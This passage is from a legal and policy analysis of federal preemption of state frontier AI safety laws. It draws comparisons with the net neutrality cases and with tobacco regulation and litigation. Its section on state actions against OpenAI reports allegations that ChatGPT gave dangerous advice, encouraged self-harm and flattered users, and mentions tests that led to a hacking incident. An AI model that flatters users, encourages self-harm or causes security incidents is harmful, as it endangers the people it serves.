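The trade associations appealed, arguing that SB 822 conflicted with the federal decision to regulate broadband lightly. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). An agency's decision that a subject is best left unregulated can displace state rules, but only if the agency has the power to regulate that subject. Otherwise, the absence of federal rules reflects only the limits of the agency's authority. The Communications Act limited the FCC's power to regulate information services, but those limits did not apply to the states. The associations dropped the case that May.

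The Second Circuit applied the same reasoning to a law that went further. New York's Affordable Broadband Act requires internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for $15 a month or a faster one for $20. ACA Connects, a trade association of smaller providers, and other groups challenged it. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), a divided panel held that the FCC could not keep states from regulating rates that the agency itself had no power to regulate. The dissenting judge thought federal law had long reserved the rates of interstate communications services to the federal government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

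The FCC tried to restore its own net neutrality rules in 2024. The Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025, holding that the Communications Act makes broadband an information service. The FCC therefore could not easily recover the power it had given up, and SB 822 stayed in force.

The Trump administration then attached conditions to federal funding. In October 2025, Roth said that states accepting BEAD grants must exempt the internet providers involved from net neutrality rules, according to Brodkin (2025), in *Trump admin demands states exempt ISPs from net neutrality and price laws*. The administration argued that such rules are a form of rate regulation, which the law behind BEAD does not allow. That argument is open to dispute, but it relies on the broadband statute and concerns broadband companies, whereas the threat over AI laws does neither.

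### What the rule means for the FCC and the FTC

The FCC has a weaker claim to authority over AI than it had over broadband. Internet providers transmit communications, the subject of the Communications Act. AI developers use the internet to reach their customers, as banks and airlines do. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule requiring digital televisions to recognize a copy-protection signal, because the FCC could not regulate what a device does with a program after receiving it. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is even further removed from transmission than what that rule covered.

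If the FCC cannot set a disclosure standard for AI models, *Mozilla* implies that it cannot use one to preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. *ACA Connects* and *James* bind federal trial courts in California and New York, but not in Illinois. Courts would also defer less to the FCC's reading of the Communications Act than the D.C. Circuit did in 2019, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires them to decide for themselves what a statute allows an agency to do.

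The FTC has a better starting point because Section 5 covers most businesses, including AI developers, so *Mozilla* does not defeat its claim outright. But the FTC's power over companies' deceptive and unfair conduct does not extend to judging state laws. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit struck down an FTC rule that treated certain state restrictions on optometrists as unfair practices. The court held that a state making law is not one of the "persons, partnerships, or corporations" over which Congress gave the agency power.

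The FTC has little basis for a preemption claim against the frontier safety laws, since publishing a safety framework is unlikely to deceive a customer. A stricter law might make models refuse detailed help with a pathogen, which would suppress accurate information, but a model that openly refuses does not mislead the user. The FTC's theory would apply more naturally if a state required a model to secretly give a subtly wrong answer.

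### Where the comparison weakens

AI has no equivalent of the Communications Act, so no agency can claim to be in charge of it. This favors the states in the short term. But the states won the net neutrality cases because the FCC lacked power, and Congress could give an agency power over frontier models in a single statute. That agency might then preempt state safety laws by deciding that developers should face few rules or none. The net neutrality decisions would offer the states little protection, because that decision would be within the agency's authority.

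The legal claims also differ. The internet providers relied mainly on preemption, so they had few other claims left once they lost on it. AI developers can bring a First Amendment case whether or not any federal agency has power over them, so a defeat for the FCC or the FTC would not make SB 53's reporting duties any safer from that challenge.

California's net neutrality law was also easier to suspend than SB 53 would be, because it had not yet taken effect. SB 53 is already in force, and developers have built their compliance around it. New York and Illinois are more exposed to a request for delay because their laws have not yet taken effect. A state that agreed to wait for a federal case to end could wait a long time. The Justice Department dropped its suit against the net neutrality law only after a change of president, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

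## Preemption by Congress

Unlike the president and federal agencies, Congress can override state AI laws. Its power to do this, and to regulate developers itself, is clear because developers sell AI across state lines. Members have proposed overriding state laws several times since May 2025, but none of the proposals has become law. The first would have blocked state laws without replacing them. Proposals from mid-2026 paired preemption with federal safety duties, some of which were stricter than California's.

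### The parts of a preemption clause

The scope of a preemption clause depends heavily on its verb. A federal law that overrides state laws "relating to" a subject reaches almost anything connected with that subject. The federal spam law overrides only state laws that "expressly regulate" commercial email, so a judge mainly has to read the state law's text. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) places "specifically regulating," the phrase in a June 2026 draft, between these two phrases.

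The clause also determines whether the federal rules are a floor or a ceiling. The federal health privacy rules are a floor, so states may protect patients more strictly. Under a ceiling, states may not add to the federal rules even if those rules prove too weak. Some clauses include a sunset, a date on which they expire and states regain their powers.

A savings clause in a preemption law lists the state powers that the law leaves alone. Federal AI bills usually save state laws that apply to businesses in general, such as those on fraud and civil rights. Such a clause does little to protect a state frontier safety law, which applies only to AI developers.

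### How a few words could decide whether SB 53 survives

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. Section 9 would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" regarding outside audits, incident reports, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has rules on incident reports and catastrophic risk disclosures.

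The word "new" in the bill is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, since they have applied since January 2026, and that the bill blocks only duties added later. Developers would reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that a ban on enforcing state laws makes most sense if it covers existing ones. The sponsors intended the developers' reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But judges start with the text and may give a sponsor's summary little weight.

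The first row of the table uses the bill's wording. The other rows are hypothetical changes.

| Wording | SB 53's reporting duties | A stricter state reporting law passed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| "Adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations" | Probably displaced, though "new" gives California an argument | Displaced |
| The same, without "new" | Displaced | Displaced |
| "Adopt after this Act becomes law" instead of "adopt or enforce" | Survive | Displaced |
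| Only obligations "less strict than this Act's" | Survive where they match or exceed the federal duties | Survives |

Even under the developers' reading, parts of SB 53 would remain in force. Its whistleblower clause falls outside the three areas. The duty to follow one's own safety framework arguably does too, because it concerns conduct more than disclosure. A state could still try to require secure model weights or ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. Developers would argue that this conflicts with the federal scheme. They could cite the savings clause, which protects state rules on the use of AI only if those rules impose "no substantive obligations" on developers' training, evaluation or release of models.

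### Two attempts in 2025

The House passed the first preemption proposal in May 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The main exceptions were for generally applicable laws and laws that made AI easier to deploy. Obernolte supported this moratorium, which would have replaced state AI laws with what Bullock calls "essentially nothing."

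In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money so it could stay in a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House version. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and people's likenesses, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

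*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection" of a moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the moratorium once they had lost. The senators also had no federal safety rules to weigh against the state laws.

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard," as Jung (2026) recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the idea in December. Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws days later. Some Republicans had wanted to keep state laws that protect children or prevent fraud, according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The report identified Leading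 the Future, a political group funded by large Silicon Valley investors, as a major supporter of preemption, and Americans for Responsible Innovation as an opponent.

### The White House framework

The administration sent Congress its own recommendations in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, they called for a national standard and for preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," while preserving some state authority. The framework was a template for legislation, so its effect on SB 53 would depend on how Congress defined an undue burden. SB 53's duty to publish safety documents is light compared with licensing, but a leaked draft of Trump's order had already described the law as burdensome.

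At about the same time, a Senate Republican proposal included a Department of Energy program to study frontier risks, such as loss of control over a model. Blackburn also sought to write the first federal framework, with strict protections for children, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

### The June 2026 draft

Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more representatives from each party, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks and submit to licensed auditors.

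The bill's supporters and critics disagreed about how many state laws it would displace. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed California's AB 2013 on training data and part of another California law on marking AI-generated media as laws the bill would displace. It said the three frontier safety laws would be "federalized." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would have given xAI three years of relief from AB 2013. xAI is still seeking relief from that law in the Ninth Circuit.

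Bullock expected courts to go further. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and the tests a developer runs before release. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk worked as a rule for slaughterhouses, and federal law barred states from adding such rules. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots could count as a rule on development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

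Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's SB 26-189 and parts of a Texas AI law that ban developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Several states' child-safety laws for chatbots were also at risk. That helps explain why the draft drew opposition from well beyond AI safety groups. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), industry, civil society and labor groups all objected.

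Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk but thought it did not justify preemption. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum questioned where development ends and deployment begins.

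### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. It replaced the broad category of AI development with the three areas listed in Section 9, and it explicitly preserved state laws on children's safety and on states' own use of AI. AB 2013 would probably remain in force, because it requires summaries of training data for consumers rather than disclosures about catastrophic risk.

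The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but backed the new bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Bullock still saw flaws but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", a quotation included in *What They’re Saying*, her office's collection of supporters' praise and some reservations.

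One of these came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Section 9 would take effect without delay, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks and hire auditors. California could therefore lose the power to require a framework up to a year before the federal requirement began.

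The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause also covers AI developers of every size, but its duty to publish a safety framework applies only to those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. California now requires a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. If that developer had spent $800 million on AI over the three years, it would have no such duty under the bill, and California could not impose one. The Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

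The FRONTIER Act's preemption also has no sunset. States would lose fewer powers than under the June draft, but they would lose them indefinitely. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

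### What each proposal offered in return

The June draft's duties come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft.

| Proposal | State powers removed | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version (May 2025) | Enforcing most AI-specific laws, for 10 years | None |
| Defense bill attempt (late 2025) | State AI laws, with exceptions under discussion | Leaders dropped it before a vote |
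| White House framework (March 2026) | AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard for Congress to write |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for 3 years | Safety frameworks; reports on new models; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; licensed auditors; whistleblower protection |
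| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Safety frameworks; reports on new models; incident reports; yearly audits; continuing outside assessment of the largest developers; emergency orders to suspend a model |

The last row includes powers that no state has. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals.

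State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but they would be enforcing Congress's rules instead of their states'. A state's case would pause if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation. The bill would also limit state law by making licensed verifiers immune from state lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue verifiers only in federal court, and only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

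### What developers have asked for

In its March 2025 comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, the company asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 adopted a limited version of that idea for incident reports.

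Google had also sought a national approach, and that June it went further. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, however, publicly disagreed with a ban on state regulation.

Andreessen Horowitz published a roadmap for federal legislation in December 2025. The firm wanted the federal government to govern how companies develop models and states to police harmful uses. That division resembles the June draft's line between development and deployment. The firm also accepted a national transparency standard.

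Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a June 2025 New York Times op-ed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard that could later supersede state laws. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it said it still preferred federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." In 2026 it asked that any preemption be narrow.

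Amodei went further in November 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. If Congress paired duties like these with preemption, the public would get far more in exchange than OpenAI's voluntary partnership offered in 2025.

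A federal standard would benefit some developers more than others. Bullock describes the safety framework that xAI published under SB 53 as "barebones" and argues that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Federal minimum standards could force xAI to add detail, while a competitor with an already detailed framework might have little to change.

### After the midterm elections

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January. The FRONTIER Act and every other pending bill will expire when the current Congress ends, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

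A moratorium on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties now has little chance of passing. House plans from November 2026 would set minimum federal rules and keep stricter state laws. Trump could veto such a bill, since he has demanded a single standard, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law therefore probably needs both his signature and Democratic votes. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

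Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the most likely starting point for a deal because it has sponsors from both parties and leaves most state AI laws alone. If the two sides cannot agree even on this limited preemption, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect as planned.

### One national standard or many

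The best argument for a national standard is that the federal government can do things no state can. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient unless a regulator licenses them and polices conflicts of interest, and he doubts that Illinois has the staff and expertise to do that well. National security decisions also belong with the federal government. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The FRONTIER Act would replace such ad hoc decisions with a process that requires written findings, deadlines and a right to a hearing.

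A single standard would also spare developers from conflicting rules, though that benefit is small while the three frontier safety laws remain so similar.

The best argument against a ceiling is that Congress might not update it. States passed three frontier safety laws in less than a year, while Congress has passed none. If models become much more dangerous in 2028, a state could respond within one legislative session, unless a federal law written for the models of 2026 prevented it. The June draft's sunset would have limited that risk, but the draft would still have blocked state laws through most of 2029.

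A ceiling also makes safety depend on the Commerce Department's willingness to act. Bullock noted that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. State attorneys general could sue developers for breaking federal rules, but they could not write stronger ones, even if the department's rules were weak.

Federal reporting duties would face the same First Amendment objections as SB 53's. If a developer persuaded a court to strike down the federal duty to publish risk assessments, the court might leave the preemption clause in force, since judges usually try to save the rest of a statute. Neither Congress's rule nor California's would then apply. Congress could prevent this by making preemption last only as long as the matching federal duty is in effect.

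Most of the advantages of federal regulation do not require preempting state law. The Commerce Department could license auditors and suspend dangerous models while California kept SB 53. The main reason to include preemption is political. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it, and Trahan accepted it in exchange for federal safety duties that Republicans might otherwise have refused.

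## What the tobacco industry did and how far the comparison holds

Congress has traded a federal safety rule for preemption before. In 1965 it required a health warning on cigarette packs and barred the states from requiring a different one. Cigarette companies used that law and its 1969 successor against states and smokers for the next four decades. They also persuaded state legislatures to override city smoking rules and challenged new warnings as compelled speech. State attorneys general eventually won large concessions by suing under general laws, and several attorneys general are now using such laws against OpenAI.

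### A mild warning in exchange for preemption

In January 1964 the U.S. surgeon general reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the FTC adopted a rule that would have required cigarette packs and advertisements to carry warnings of death from cancer and other diseases. Several states began writing their own rules.

The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 replaced all this with one sentence on the pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The act barred anyone from requiring any other health statement on packs or, until mid-1969, any warning in advertisements. Congress said it wanted to spare commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules, and opponents of state AI laws now make a similar argument about a patchwork of state rules.

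The companies opposed warnings at first, but they came to see that a weak one could help them. The historian Allan Brandt, in *The Cigarette Century* (2007), describes the act as a victory for the companies, partly because they could argue in court that a smoker who had read the label accepted the risk. Lawsuits were already their main worry. Two visitors from the British tobacco industry reported in 1964 that a committee of senior lawyers controlled the American companies' policy on smoking and health.

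The 1969 law changed the warning on cigarette packs from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. In return, it barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising or promotion. California's Senate had just voted to ban cigarette advertising altogether. Even the broadcast ban helped the companies, because stations that ran cigarette commercials had been required to give free airtime to antismoking messages.

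*The Policy Dystopia Model*, an analysis of tobacco companies' political activity, classifies the outcomes they sought. The companies preferred to defeat a policy, and if they couldn't, they tried to delay or weaken it. They also tried to make later rules harder to pass. The label laws achieved the last two aims.

### How far the label laws reached

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family's lawsuit reached the Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). The Court held that the 1965 law had displaced only state statutes and regulations, so it did not stop smokers from suing. The 1969 wording was broader, and the controlling opinion applied it to lawsuits too. Smokers could no longer claim that a company should have put stronger warnings in its advertisements after 1969, but they could still claim that it had lied, broken an express promise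 or conspired to hide the facts.

Massachusetts lost much more in *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001). In 1999 its attorney general had banned outdoor tobacco advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The state argued that it was regulating where advertisements appeared, not what they said about health. Five justices held that the federal cigarette labeling law preempted the ban for cigarettes, because a rule meant to keep children from smoking was still "based on smoking and health." That law did not cover cigars or smokeless tobacco, but the Court struck down the ban for those products too, on free-speech grounds.

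A law that most people saw as a labeling rule thus blocked a restriction on billboards 32 years later. In 2009, Congress changed the clause to let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content.

General consumer law survived better. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine said that the word "light" on cigarette packs had deceived them. The Court let the case proceed, 5–4, because Maine's statute imposed a general duty not to deceive, which was not "based on smoking and health."

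### Overriding city smoking rules

Cities and counties passed many of the earliest strong rules on smoking in workplaces and restaurants. In 1985 the industry began urging state legislatures to take away local governments' power to pass such rules, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025). The industry argued publicly that businesses in different towns needed a "level playing field." In internal documents, companies worried that strong smoke-free laws would make smoking less acceptable and reduce sales, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012). Companies also had more influence over state legislatures than over local governments. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, admitted this in 1995.

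Many of the resulting state laws combined preemption with weak statewide limits full of exemptions. Mowery and colleagues used databases of local laws and a national survey to compare the 18 states that preempted local rules at the end of 2001 with the rest. States with preemption averaged 34.8 local smoking ordinances, compared with 80.8 in the others. But the numbers varied so much within each group that the difference was not statistically significant.

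Indoor workers were also more likely to have smoke-free workplaces in states that let cities pass their own smoking rules, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06) after adjustment for cigarette taxes, state smoking laws and other factors. Current smokers were less likely to support smoke-free rules in states with preemption, and that difference was statistically significant. Because the data cover a single point in time, we can't tell whether preemption came before these differences. States where smoking was popular may have been quicker to preempt.

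Chakraborty and colleagues had a better design for that question because they followed states from 1999 to 2021. In their statistical model, preemption of workplace rules went with about 0.37 fewer localities passing such rules per state per year. That is a small average, and it hides large differences:

| State | Localities passing smoke-free workplace laws under preemption | After repeal |
|---|---|---|
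| Illinois | 2 | 27 |
| Louisiana | 0 | 21 |
| Iowa | 0 | 2 |
| New Jersey | 3 | 1 |
| Nevada | 0 | 0 |

Preemption mattered most where towns were ready to act, and it may also have affected health. Mowery and colleagues describe a study in Oregon, where the state let existing local ordinances stand but blocked new ones. Nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers in towns barred from passing ordinances had higher levels of a tobacco carcinogen in their bodies than those in towns that kept theirs.

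States are now in the position cities were in then. If Congress had barred states from going further after California passed SB 53, Illinois could not have added independent audits.

### Seventeen years without graphic warnings

In 2009 Congress directed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require nine new cigarette warnings with color pictures of the effects of smoking (Tobacco Law Blog, *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit*, 2025), but American cigarette packs still don't carry them.

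| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | FDA issues its first rule, with nine images |
| August 2012 | D.C. Circuit strikes it down as compelled speech |
| March 2020 | FDA issues a second rule, with eleven warnings |
| December 2022 | A Texas judge strikes that down on free-speech grounds |
| March 2024 | Fifth Circuit reverses the Texas judge |
| January 2025 | The Texas judge postpones the rule on other grounds |
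| August 2025 | A Georgia judge throws the rule out nationwide |
| August 2026 | Fifth Circuit upholds the postponement |

The two appeals courts disagreed about what the images convey. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit thought they were meant to provoke emotion rather than inform, so it refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. It applied intermediate scrutiny instead, and the FDA lost for lack of evidence because the agency itself had estimated the effect on smoking rates at only 0.088 percent. The same court later rejected part of this reasoning in another case.

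In 2024 the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and found the second set of warnings "factual and uncontroversial," according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. The ruling helps states defending AI disclosure laws. If a picture of a diseased body can be a factual disclosure, a table of a model's test results should be one too, though a forecast of catastrophe may not be.

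After the FDA's victory, cigarette packs still carried no picture warnings. FBT Gibbons' *FDA's Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold* explains that the case went back to Texas because the companies had also claimed that the agency exceeded its powers. In the August 2026 opinion, Judge Willett (2026) objected that Congress had prescribed nine warnings and the FDA had required eleven. The Georgia judge faulted the agency for not disclosing raw data, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia judge scraps FDA rule for cigarette packaging* (2025). The FDA appealed that ruling, and Philip Morris was still filing briefs in April 2026 (Caulder, *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss*, 2026).

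A developer that loses on free speech grounds could likewise challenge how an agency wrote its rules. California's SB 53 leaves fairly little to challenge this way, because the legislature put the main duties in the statute. Colorado's SB 26-189 leaves more, since the attorney general has to fill in the details.

### How the states got round preemption

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The companies had long told juries that smokers chose to smoke, an argument they could not make about a state. Other states sued too, using general laws against fraud, unfair business practices and restraint of trade, and many hired private law firms to help.

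The lawsuits also forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others in 1996 by settling with several states, and later agreed to help the states against them.

The other companies sought a national deal in 1997. They would have paid $368.5 billion and accepted federal regulation in return for limits on lawsuits, but the deal needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in the Senate in June 1998. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for about $40 billion over 25 years. On November 23, 1998, the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. They agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that.

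The companies also agreed to:

- stop advertising on billboards and public transport, and stop using cartoon characters or targeting young people
- close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, a body they had used to cast doubt on the science
- put documents from the lawsuits online
- pay for a national foundation to discourage smoking
- bring no new challenges to state and local tobacco laws passed before June 1998.

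Preemption applies to requirements that a state imposes, so it did not block restrictions the companies had agreed to by contract. The states therefore ended cigarette billboards nationwide less than three years before the Supreme Court ruled that Massachusetts could not ban them near schools.

In return, the states gave up their claims. They also became partly dependent on cigarette sales, because the payments rise and fall with sales. The companies covered much of the cost by raising prices, which probably reduced smoking more than the states' spending. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that from 2000 to 2005 states put only about 3.5 percent of the payments into tobacco control.

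### The states and OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. His office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they sold ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it gave users dangerous advice, encouraged self-harm and collected children's data without their parents' consent. Florida can bring the case without an AI statute because it relies on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and on older claims such as negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Like the states that sued tobacco companies, Florida is using a private law firm, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

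On June 12 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. It asked for documents about advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, minors and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general. A subpoena is not an accusation, but a company's internal documents can become evidence against it, as they did in the tobacco cases.

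In an August letter that came closer to frontier safety, several attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop tests that had led to a hacking incident until it could show that it could run them responsibly, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama also issued its own subpoena under consumer protection law.

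Florida's suit does not rest on an AI statute, so OpenAI could not challenge one as xAI did in California, Colorado and Minnesota. It first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that the dispute was federal because Florida's complaint cites the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). Florida had expected this, and its complaint disclaims any federal claim and cites the act only as evidence of unfairness under Florida law. In September the judge held that complete preemption did not apply and sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)), by which time the dispute over jurisdiction had taken most of the summer.

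On September 28, Florida asked the state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). No ruling on the request is known.

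OpenAI's likely defenses appear in private lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also invoked the First Amendment, but a widow in one of the cases says it cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

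These defenses work better against claims about what ChatGPT told its users than against claims about OpenAI's advertising. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertisements, and a company can deceive customers about a service as easily as about a product. The state's safest legal basis is the general duty not to deceive, as in *Altria*. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that the attorney general has broad standing under that law (*Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026)).

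### Where the comparison fails

Cigarette companies hid what they knew. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had defrauded the public for decades.

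Unlike cigarette companies, AI developers have often warned the public about the dangers of their technology. Altman signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By late September 2026, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

Florida uses the warnings against OpenAI, alleging in its complaint that the company and Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity," and released it anyway. Although a developer that publishes its fears is harder to accuse of fraud, it is easier to accuse of negligence because it cannot say the harm was unforeseeable. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to recommend silence about risks. The reporting duties in the frontier safety laws would counteract that.

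A company can also be open about distant dangers while staying silent about nearer ones. Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Walker and Lotz cite reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior when the public knew of dozens. Most of the incidents examined had caused no known harm. So far there are allegations and open investigations, but no findings comparable to Kessler's.

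A bigger difference is that the worst harms from AI are forecasts. By the 1990s epidemiologists could estimate how many people smoking killed, and states could add up their Medicaid bills. No state can recover costs from a developer for an attack that hasn't happened, and lawyers doubt that anyone can sue to prevent one, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. Florida is trying to get around this by citing present harms to children and recent hacks in its request for an injunction controlling models that OpenAI has yet to build. A judge could more easily grant the part of the request about minors.

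AI also does far more good than cigarettes. Plaintiffs can prove a design defective by showing that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI can list benefits that no cigarette maker could. These benefits also make the case for uniform national rules more credible, since a bad state law could deprive people of them. Developers are also less united than the cigarette companies were before Liggett defected, as Anthropic's support for SB 53 showed.

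### What still applies

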